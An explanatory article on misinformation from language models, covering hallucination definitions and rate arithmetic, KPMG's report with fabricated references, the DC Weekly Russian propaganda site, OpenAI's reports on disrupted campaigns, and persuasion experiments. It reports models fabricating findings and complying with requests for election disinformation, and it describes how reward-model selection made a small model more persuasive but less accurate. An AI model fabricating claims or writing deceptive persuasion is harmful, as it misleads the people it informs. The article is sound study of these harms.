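# Misinformation from language models, and how to judge claims of low hallucination rates

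## What language models change about misinformation, and what a hallucination rate is

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody makes or spreads to deceive. Both are far older than computers, but in the 2020s large language models became a new source of them in everyday use. These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they write text in reply to a request. People use them to draft reports, summarise documents and look up facts, and some of what the models write is wrong. Such errors are usually called "hallucinations". Companies that sell language models, and researchers who test them, publish hallucination rates to show how often the errors occur. The published figures range from a tiny fraction of one per cent to well over half. Models differ, but much of that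 range comes from people counting different things.

### Likely text and true text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. To train the model, developers run it over an enormous amount of human writing, and at each point an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later rounds of training turn the model into a helpful assistant, but it still writes one token at a time.

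OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that in that first stage the model gets only examples of fluent language, with no labels marking sentences as true or false. For many questions this is enough. "Paris" follows "the capital of France is" in so many documents that the likely continuation is also the true one. Spelling follows patterns too, and large models rarely misspell. A stranger's date of birth follows no pattern. After "was born on", some date is overwhelmingly likely to come next, but if the right one appeared only once in the training text, or never, the model has almost no basis for choosing it over any other. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different dates, all wrong. They also asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation and got three wrong titles.

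Each of those answers had the right form but false content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US government's standards body, calls such errors "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", because the same statistical prediction that produces accurate text sometimes produces inaccurate text. A model can still avoid some errors by declining to answer, though common ways of scoring models reward guessing over saying "I don't know".

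### What is different from older falsehoods

Language models combine four properties that older sources of falsehood mostly had separately or in weaker form. Rumours, for example, never had a visible author, and advertisers have tailored their messages for decades.

The most basic change is that a model's prose is equally fluent whether or not its content is accurate. Readers have long treated good writing as rough evidence that the writer knows the subject, since someone who garbles the name of a drug, for example, has probably not read the trial. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a study of poetry workshops about environmental change. The summary credited the study with proof that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study was qualitative, did not look at memory and contained no such number. Illingworth caught the error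 only from having written the study, and other readers would have had just a confident summary with a precise figure.

In the experiments reported in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read explanations written by models and judged how likely the answers were to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wording such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. So readers can use a warning when they get one, and the risk is wrong text that comes without one.

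A language model can also write a false article with names, figures and references in seconds, for almost no money, when it once took a person an afternoon. Checking has not sped up as much. Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and confirm a single figure, and perhaps ten to read around it, so a page with twenty figures can take most of an hour to verify.

Language models can also tailor misinformation to its readers. A newspaper prints one story for everyone, whereas a model can rewrite the story for a pensioner, a nurse or a teenager, in the reader's own language, and then answer the reader's objections. NIST warns that generative systems could help malicious actors aim disinformation at particular demographics. It is easy to show that models can produce tailored text cheaply, but finding out whether that text changes anyone's mind requires experiments.

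Finally, a chatbot presents the falsehood as a direct answer, in an even tone and with no visible author. A search engine lists pages under their publishers' names, so a reader can discount a company blog or a tabloid before reading it. Many products now use retrieval, meaning they fetch documents from the web or a database for the model to draw on, and they attach links. The links help readers who open them, provided the linked pages are reliable.

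### By accident and on purpose

Falsehoods from a language model can spread by accident or on purpose. An honest user may ask a question, get a wrong answer and pass it on. Others use a model to produce falsehoods, as the operators of at least one propaganda website have done. NIST likewise distinguishes between unintentional misinformation, which it links particularly to model errors, and disinformation from an actor with "explicit intent to deceive or cause harm".

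Accidental and deliberate misinformation need different remedies. A more accurate model protects honest users but does very little to stop propagandists, who want the false article. Hallucination rates apply only to accidental misinformation. A model that never misstated a fact when asked a straight question would have a rate of zero, but it could still write excellent propaganda on request.

A report by KPMG, one of the "big four" accounting and consulting firms, shows how extensive accidental misinformation can be. KPMG's international arm published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. It examines how companies around the world use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answering questions. According to *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an investigation published by the company GPTZero in June 2026, only five of the report's 45 references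 accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 had paraphrased titles or invented components attached to a source that probably exists, and 12 were too vague to trace.

The case studies had problems beyond their bad references, which might be only sloppy formatting. GPTZero compared KPMG's text with the 33 sources it could match. Twelve supported the text, seven partly supported it and 14 did not support it. KPMG wrote that the East Japan Railway Company used AI agents to recommend trips and predict disruptions, but the reference led to a 2019 press release with no mention of AI. The "agents" in the source for a case study of the Dutch telecoms firm KPN were human beings. KPMG also wrote, without a citation, that the airline Emirates had a mobile chatbot named Sara that could change passengers' flights, but Sara is a robot assistant that cannot change bookings.

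GPTZero sells a tool for checking citations, so it had an interest in finding bad ones. The organisations that KPMG wrote about provide stronger evidence. *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a *Financial Times* article that Swissinfo republished, includes their replies. UBS called KPMG's account of the bank's AI agents "factually incorrect". Swiss Federal Railways said the passage about its service was "not accurate", and Transport for London called its own entry "misleading". KPMG had also said that NHS Greater Manchester had agents that triage patients and predict readmissions, but its source was a press release about a tool for lung cancer.

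KPMG took the report off some of its websites. A spokesman said that the firm "takes the accuracy and integrity of its published content seriously", that it was investigating the circumstances, and that it expected staff to follow its guidelines on AI, including human checks of content and sources. GPTZero inferred that a language model produced the false passages because they repeatedly paraphrased titles and listed topics as authors, errors that people seldom make so consistently. It is a good inference, but the spokesman, in the remarks quoted, did not confirm it or say how the passages came about.

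GPTZero found that trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had already repeated material from the report, and that ChatGPT and Gemini had cited it. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls such claims "second-hand hallucinations", and a reader who would doubt a chatbot may well trust them when they come from KPMG. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) covers a similar failure in work for the Australian government, which came to light when a researcher flagged it. According to AB magazine, a publication for accountants, EY Canada recalled a report in May 2026 after one investigation judged up to 60% of its references to be hallucinated. Nobody has suggested that these firms meant to deceive their readers. They spread misinformation by accident because someone failed to check the reports.

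### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

In the broad sense, a hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is either false or unsupported by the source the model was given. This definition combines two standards, factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness (agreement with the source). *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a test of machine-written summaries, includes an example in which a passage contains the claim that water has a smell, and a model's summary has "water is odorless". The summary is true but the passage does not support it, so it is factual but unfaithful. Conversely, a chatbot that accurately repeats KPMG's sentence about UBS, with a link to KPMG's report, is faithful to its source but wrong about the bank.

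True but unsupported statements are common enough to change a model's measured hallucination rate. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), an early study in which people checked summaries by hand, notes that "Hallucinations are not necessarily erroneous". For one of the systems tested, about 73% of summaries added to or contradicted the source, and roughly a tenth of those were true. Bao and colleagues labelled unsupported additions "benign" if a reader would accept or even welcome them. They scored the same set of difficult summaries in two ways. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a hallucination rate of 49% when they counted only the clearly unwanted cases and 84% when they also counted the benign and doubtful ones, which moved it from fourth place among ten models to a tie for seventh.

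Researchers do not agree on how to use the terms "hallucination" and "faithfulness." The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats failures of factuality and faithfulness as two types of hallucination. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose limiting "hallucination" to output that conflicts with the user's input or the training data. By their definition, a model that accurately repeats a mistake from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. *HalluScore* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean whether the answer interprets the user's question correctly, and it counts a cautious answer as free of hallucination.

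In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile differing definitions of hallucination. In their opening example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A specialist in summarisation might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text, while a specialist in general question answering might call it correct.

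They propose that anyone who measures hallucination first state a reference world *W*, which is whatever counts as the truth for the task (a document, a database, the real world), and a policy *P* for what prevails when sources conflict. An evaluator then breaks the output *y* into separate claims and marks each one true, false or unknown relative to *W* and *P*. The output contains a hallucination if and only if at least one claim is false. A claim that nobody can verify is marked unknown and does not count as a hallucination, although a test of strict faithfulness would count it. Evaluators still choose the reference world themselves, but the definition requires them to state their choice, which published rates often leave implicit.

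NIST uses the term "confabulation" instead of "hallucination" for confidently presented content that is erroneous or false. The term includes output that departs from the prompt or contradicts something earlier in the same conversation. According to NIST's document, some commenters object that "hallucination" attributes human characteristics to software. "Confabulation" is only a modest improvement, because it is itself a psychiatric term for false memories that a patient sincerely believes.

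### The general form of a rate

Whatever the definition, a hallucination rate is a fraction:

hallucination rate = outputs counted as hallucinated ÷ outputs counted in total

A hallucination rate depends on decisions about both the number of hallucinations and the total it is divided by. GPTZero marked 16 of KPMG's 45 references as outright hallucinations, which gives a rate of 36%. Another 12 seemed to match a real page but mostly had the wrong title, and including them raises the rate to 62% (28 out of 45). Counting only the 16 and leaving the 12 untraceable references out of the total, since nobody could judge them, gives 48% (16 out of 33). Liu and colleagues ask what a claim that some technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" is measuring, and readers can't tell without both numbers and the rules behind them.

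A hallucination rate depends mainly on five choices. The first is the prompt set, the questions or tasks on which testers run the model. Questions about obscure birthdays will produce more errors than questions about capital cities. The second is the unit. A claim-level rate is the share of individual factual statements that are wrong, while a response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error. The third is how to treat abstentions, responses in which the model declines to answer or says that it does not know. Testers may count them as successes, count them as failures, or exclude them from the total. The fourth is the grader, a person or another language model that decides whether each output is correct and sometimes makes mistakes. The fifth is the product settings, such as whether the model can search the web and how much computation it uses for each answer. A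 customer may use a configuration that nobody tested.

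## A propaganda website that began writing with a language model

DC Weekly looked like a small American news site, with a professional layout and new stories every day, but its named reporters did not exist. In December 2023 the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub revealed that the site belonged to a Russian influence campaign. Its operators had been writing articles with a language model since September. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's output before and after that change.

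The campaign used DC Weekly to give invented stories an American source. Most of these stories alleged corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress. The operators also filled the site with thousands of ordinary news items taken from other outlets, which made it look like a real newspaper. They began using a language model to rewrite these ordinary items.

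### How the researchers dated the change

Before the site was publicly exposed, Wack and colleagues downloaded a nearly complete record of it. They analysed the 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023. They could trace every story posted until 20 September to one of a few other websites, mainly The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and the Russian state broadcaster RT. The operators had copied the text word for word, sometimes replacing the original outlet's name with their own site's.

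Searches for sentences from articles the site published from 20 September onward found no matches. Many of these stories still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as an article that another outlet had published the same day. One story from 20 September also contained a leftover line stating that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. The date for the site's switch to a language model is therefore based on a change in all the text as well as on that line.

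The model replaced plagiarism, which was almost free. But a plagiarist needs sources that already have the right slant. With a model, the operators could take a story from Fox News, or from Russian state media in another language, and publish it in English with the slant they wanted.

### More articles, about as convincing

After the site began writing with a language model, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. This estimate is conservative because output had slowed in the two months before the switch, and the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline. They could not observe the operators' costs or staffing, and they acknowledge that something else inside the operation may have changed at the same time.

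To measure the range of topics, they used a topic model, a statistical method that finds recurring themes in a set of texts and estimates how much of each article belongs to each theme. They then calculated the entropy of every article:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to theme i. An article on a single theme has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as the article spreads over more themes. With 28 themes, the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The paper calls this almost double, but it is an increase of about 55%. The measure also suits its purpose badly because it captures how mixed a typical article is. A site with one article on each of 28 subjects would score zero.

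A second analysis, which is easier to interpret, used software to score articles from June and October 2023 on how strongly they matched descriptions such as "mentions guns", on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The score for international news also rose, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, which must explain part of the shift, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers cannot tell whether the operators intended this mix of subjects.

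To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They used only articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so that the change of topics would not distort the comparison, and picked ten at random from each period. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by about 0.01 between the two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1.

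That is a respectable result for a model that is now very old, since its articles were compared with ones by professional propagandists and journalists. But a survey with 20 articles could miss a modest difference, so the result does not prove that the two sets were equally persuasive. The participants were also given the articles to read. The paper has no figures for how many people read them on the site, so it cannot show whether publishing 2.4 times as many articles brought in any more readers. It also covers only one website, which switched once, and has no similar site for comparison.

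People often say that language models give propagandists cheaper and more plentiful lies, but not better ones. DC Weekly mostly fits this description, since it published more with the model but did not become more persuasive. The lower cost is a guess, but a reasonable one, because *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people in 2016 to publish almost 1,000 items a week. The description leaves out the wider choice of material, which may have been worth as much to the operators as the volume. The study of DC Weekly does not attribute the yacht story, which spread much further than the filler, to the model.

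Other evidence also suggests that AI makes propaganda more efficient to produce. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people in Taiwan and India who make political content with AI or defend against it. They concluded that attention to deceptive deepfakes obscures more ordinary gains in productivity. An investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, told Axios (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025) that AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more companies to sell influence campaigns.

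### Later campaigns and their audiences

After DC Weekly was exposed, the people behind it soon had several near-identical sites running under the names of other American cities. The security company Recorded Future named this network CopyCop. According to an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly, CopyCop now spreads rewritten press articles over hundreds of fake websites and runs freely available models on its own servers, where AI companies can't see its requests. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) covers a study by the analytics company Graphika of nine established campaigns, some of them linked to China and Russia. All nine had started using generative AI, often badly.

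Much of the public evidence about audiences comes from OpenAI, which can see what its users request and then look for the results online. One case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) comes close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, had ChatGPT write seven short posts. OpenAI found six of them on X, each under a different account. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both posts in response to the same request, so the difference in views probably came from the accounts.

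OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (activity on one platform that does not spread) to 6. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) gives a 1 to two campaigns from China, against American data centres and tariffs, because most of their posts drew little or no reaction. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate campaign. Users in Russia promoted a supposed institute in Israel, with famous experts and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. ChatGPT wrote the promotional posts, which few people saw. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were plagiarised. OpenAI rated the campaign a low 3.

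Campaigns did better when they got into real news outlets. In February OpenAI described commentaries on African politics under the name of a scholar who apparently did not exist. The campaign's Facebook pages had at most about 3,000 followers, but African news sites published the articles, and OpenAI rated it a low 4. In October 2026 OpenAI gave its first rating of 5, its highest so far, to a Russian front posing as a research centre in Latin America. This campaign depended heavily on people. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign content with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published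 work was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

These reports are biased because they cover only campaigns that OpenAI caught using its models, and the ones it missed may be more skilful. The company also benefits if misuse of its product looks ineffective. Its account of the Rybar posts is still persuasive because it includes view and follower counts from X.

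The most prominent warning concerns campaigns that need little human supervision. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a common goal across platforms, vary what they write and adapt to reactions as they come in. The danger is that one operator with thousands of convincing personas could fake a consensus among independent people. People take cues about what is normal or true from what others seem to think, and those cues are informative only if the others judge independently.

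Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and note that Russia's 2016 Twitter operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They argue that AI could remove the limits of cost and speed on human-run campaigns like that one. This is still a forecast. In the OpenAI cases above, people were still giving the instructions, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, an October 2026 paper about Africa, describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

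### Does cheaper supply matter?

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that the supply of falsehoods has never limited how much people consume. More supply leads to more consumption only if misinformation is scarce or people want more of it than they can get. Misinformation is free and plentiful, and most of it goes unread. A small, very active group consumes most of what does get read, and its members seek it out because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand explains the difference.

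A false article has no effect until somebody sees it, and publishing more articles does not give people more time to read. Reaching readers is the expensive part, and a language model does not obviously make it cheaper.

On this view, better fakes would not change much either. Photoshop has been around for decades, but propagandists can still rely on real photographs taken out of context, because their audience cares more about the story than the quality of the image. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that the source matters more than the quality, so a poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from an ordinary user. Reliable outlets can also use AI, and people see far more reliable news than misinformation. The 2023 article therefore estimates that AI would have to increase the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times as much as that of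 reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

Changing anyone's vote is also difficult. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, about 1.7 million persuadable voters were each shown an average of 754 advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect. Personalised messages have not been much more effective. AI did not upend the 2024 elections as forecasters had expected, and politicians continued to mislead people by the usual means. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that the feared catastrophe did not happen but warn against mistaking that for stability.

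This is a strong argument that more false articles don't automatically mean more deceived people, and the Rybar posts fit it well. But most of the evidence comes from rich democracies with competitive media, as the 2023 article concedes. The article also sets aside honest users' errors, on the grounds that there is no clear way for them to spread and do serious harm. KPMG's report has since shown that such errors can spread under a trusted name, though the harm in that case seems modest.

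Another objection is that DC Weekly's filler did not need readers, because it was there to make the site look real to anyone who came for the yacht story. But the copied filler had already done that, and readers in the survey found the site no more credible after it switched to a language model.

The main question is whether AI can make misinformation easier to spread as well as easier to write. If artificial personas can win real followers and create the impression that everybody is talking about something, then distribution becomes less of the bottleneck that sceptics describe. Repetition might help these personas, since people tend to believe claims they have seen before, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (2025) raises the possibility that AI could strengthen that effect. Simon and Altay reply that the effect disappears when people do not trust the source.

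Better data could settle much of this. The sceptics' case would be weaker if a campaign's real readership grew after it adopted AI while its advertising and stock of established accounts stayed the same, if false stories reached many people who do not normally seek them out, or if personas built large genuine followings without human help. Their case would be stronger if output kept multiplying while total readership stayed flat and the same small group did most of the reading. Article counts are the easiest data to collect, but they cannot show which side is right.

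### Writing falsehoods on request

A hallucination rate covers only the errors a model makes for honest users. To find out whether a model will write falsehoods on purpose, testers have to ask for some and count how often it complies. The 2025 paper on election disinformation did this with 13 models and 2,200 requests set in British politics. Most of the models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless requests about elections, so they seem to have been avoiding the subject more than recognising bad intent. The models tested are now old, and the results do not apply to current ones.

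Refusals in actual use have been inconsistent. OpenAI reported in February that ChatGPT had declined to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The campaign apparently went ahead without its help. In the case of the data centres, the company's models refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident but wrote the comments about electricity prices, which individually look like ordinary opinions.

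A hallucination test might not have caught DC Weekly's rewritten articles. They often kept the facts and quotations of the originals, so a tester who checked only for faithfulness to those originals might have passed many of them.

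## Experiments on whether people are persuaded by fluent falsehoods

The people in the DC Weekly survey read fixed articles, but a chatbot can also answer a reader's objections. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest experiment on how such exchanges affect opinion. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with language models, and the researchers then checked the accuracy of what the models had said. The conversations moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Several changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate.

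The experiment measured political opinions, not whether people believed particular false statements. Smaller studies of how readers rate a chatbot's answers, including one from Radboud University in the Netherlands, come closer to measuring that belief.

### How the political experiment worked

The researchers ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with 76,977 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant was assigned a political position from a balanced set of 707, on subjects such as immigration, health care and tax. Participants rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Most then talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for the position, and rated the statements again. Participants needed to stay for only two turns to be paid, but the average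 conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is a difference between two averages:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

An effect of 9 points could mean that everybody moved 9 points or that a minority moved much further.

To check accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated a sample of 198 messages, and their accuracy scores correlated with the model's at 0.84.

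The correlation shows good agreement about which messages were more accurate, but it would be just as high if the grader had marked every message ten points too low. All 198 messages also came from one model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and some later models were much less accurate. The 81% is therefore less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups within one study are more reliable, because much of the grader's bias should cancel out.

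### What made models more persuasive

Conversations persuaded people more than a fixed message did. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more than the text did. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the text moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.6.

Across all the models, bigger ones were modestly more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Among the commercial models, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, while GPT-4.5 managed 10.5 and xAI's Grok 3 managed 9.1, although both are probably much larger. The March version also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute that gap to post-training, the later rounds of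 training. It is larger than the 3.2 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company can tell which part of the post-training was responsible.

The researchers also tried to train models to be more persuasive. Training a model further (fine-tuning) on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study had no detectable benefit. A reward model, which is a second model that predicts how far a reply will shift the user's opinion, worked better. At each turn the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from roughly 6 points to roughly 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. A model that small can run on a laptop, so a network such as CopyCop could easily use one. Commercial models gained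 only 0.6 points from the same method.

Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and never more than one. Some models received the participant's initial rating and written explanation, and some also received details such as age, education and party. The effect is surprisingly small given how much people worry about personalisation. But even a model with no personal data could read the participant's messages and respond to them, so the comparison measures the effect of supplying that data, not the full effect of adapting to the reader.

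Instructions to the model mattered more. The researchers randomly gave models one of eight prompts, most of them based on theories of persuasion. The most effective prompt, which was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views.

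### Why persuasion and error rose together

Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive. Comparing the eight prompts, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the plausible range is 0.09 to 0.99.

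Accuracy suffered when models made more claims. With the instruction to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than ten, and 78% were accurate. Other changes had the following effects, in percentage points:

| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
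| Reward model added to open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to fabricate information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The abstract describes the loss of accuracy as systematic, which is a little strong. Among open models with identical chat training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Still, the methods that most increased persuasion in these models also reduced accuracy.

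The experiment does not establish why, but a plausible explanation is that the first few facts in favour of a policy are usually well known and appear many times in a model's training data. By the twentieth, the model needs obscure figures and minor studies, about which it has learned little. The supply of true facts that favour one side is also limited. Meanwhile, a long list of specific claims looks like a strong case to a reader who has no time to check them. At Illingworth's rate of two minutes a figure, checking 25 claims would take 50 minutes, but the average conversation lasted nine minutes.

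If this explanation is right, the false claims are a by-product, and the researchers found some support for that. Telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points. They also compared all the experimental conditions and found no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones. False claims may still have been just as persuasive as true ones.

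Part of the drop in accuracy could come from the grader. True but obscure claims are harder to confirm by searching the web, so conversations with many of them may have been scored too low. Scores also varied between studies. GPT-4.5 with the instruction to use facts was 56% accurate in the second study and 72% in the third, a larger difference than the instruction made in either study. But measured accuracy fell with the instruction in both studies, and a grading problem would have to be large to produce GPT-4o's 16-point drop.

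Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what a determined campaigner could achieve by combining the most effective model, prompt and training. The effect was 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with the position. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in a typical conversation. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of one.

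### Lasting belief and votes

One month after the first study, the researchers contacted participants who had talked to GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. That is a respectable amount for one short conversation, and it counts against the idea that people had merely given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But most of the effect had gone, and nobody measured it again after a year.

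These studies did not measure votes, but a study in *Nature*, which Bailey and Torres (2025) summarise in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, came closer. More than 2,000 participants talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. This is much less than the typical shift on policy issues in Britain, as expected when people already know the candidates well. The shift was still measured by questionnaire, and the null results from field experiments on campaign advertising are a good reason not to convert such points into votes.

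Everyone in the British studies was also taking part in a paid survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people may not choose to sit through long, fact-heavy political arguments in ordinary life. Propagandists who already struggle to get an article read would presumably find it even harder to get a nine-minute conversation. But according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and some of those conversations are about politics. A widely used chatbot that leaned to one side, by design or by accident, would not have to find an audience first.

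That 2026 paper also tested a prediction by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce a lot of information quickly. It compared AI with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. The conversations were written, which favors a fast writer, and the debaters might do better in person.

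### Do readers notice the errors?

Most participants in the British studies probably could not have spotted a false statistic about, for example, housing policy. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that users in the Radboud study rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information just as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers.

The tie shows that good prose can make up for wrong answers in readers' ratings, but not that readers ignore the errors. The comparison is between a system that writes well but gives wrong answers and one that writes badly but gives right answers. If errors lowered a rating by one point and fluency raised it by one point, the two systems would tie even though readers had noticed the errors and marked them down. A high rating for a chatbot also doesn't show that it changed anyone's beliefs.

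In recent experimental work by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Liao and Sundar think a conversational style weakens people's usual assumption that machines lack intuition and judgement. Tools for verifying the answers made users more sceptical.

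In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people were more likely to agree with a chatbot's incorrect answers when its manner was warm, and they kept relying on the chatbot even though they had fact-checking tools. Some users always checked and others never did, so a verification button may mostly help people who were already careful. Users who consulted additional AI sources were more often right, though they may also have been more careful to begin with.

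In contrast to the other experiments, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin's *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations* found a benefit from a pleasanter chatbot. Participants took a difficult quiz with a chatbot's help, and were less susceptible to its errors when it was polite. This need not contradict the other results, since politeness is different from warmth or fluency, but it does show that a pleasanter chatbot isn't always more misleading.

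### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Language models can also talk people out of falsehoods. The best-known evidence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a 2024 study in *Science* by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, people who believed in conspiracy theories were much less convinced of them after a conversation with a chatbot. The study concludes that "it just takes a genuinely strong argument to reach them", as quoted in Kloptdatwel's *Kletsen over complottheorieen met een AI chatbot* (2024). This is more hopeful than the earlier view of many psychologists, who thought such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts could not change them.

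The blogger at Kloptdatwel tried the chatbot while posing as someone convinced that several gunmen shot President Kennedy. Its answer was fairly complete and addressed the official investigations, but the blogger still doubted that the method would be much use in practice. That is a fair worry, because a committed believer has little reason to seek out counterarguments from a chatbot, and propagandists face the same obstacle.

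The conspiracy study fits well with the British experiments. In both, facts relevant to a person's view persuaded them more than one might expect from theories in which people mainly defend their own side. The important difference was in the instructions. Costello and colleagues told the model to argue against false beliefs, while Hackenburg and colleagues told models to argue for positions on both the left and the right, and people moved towards whichever position the model argued for.

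### Persuasion with true claims

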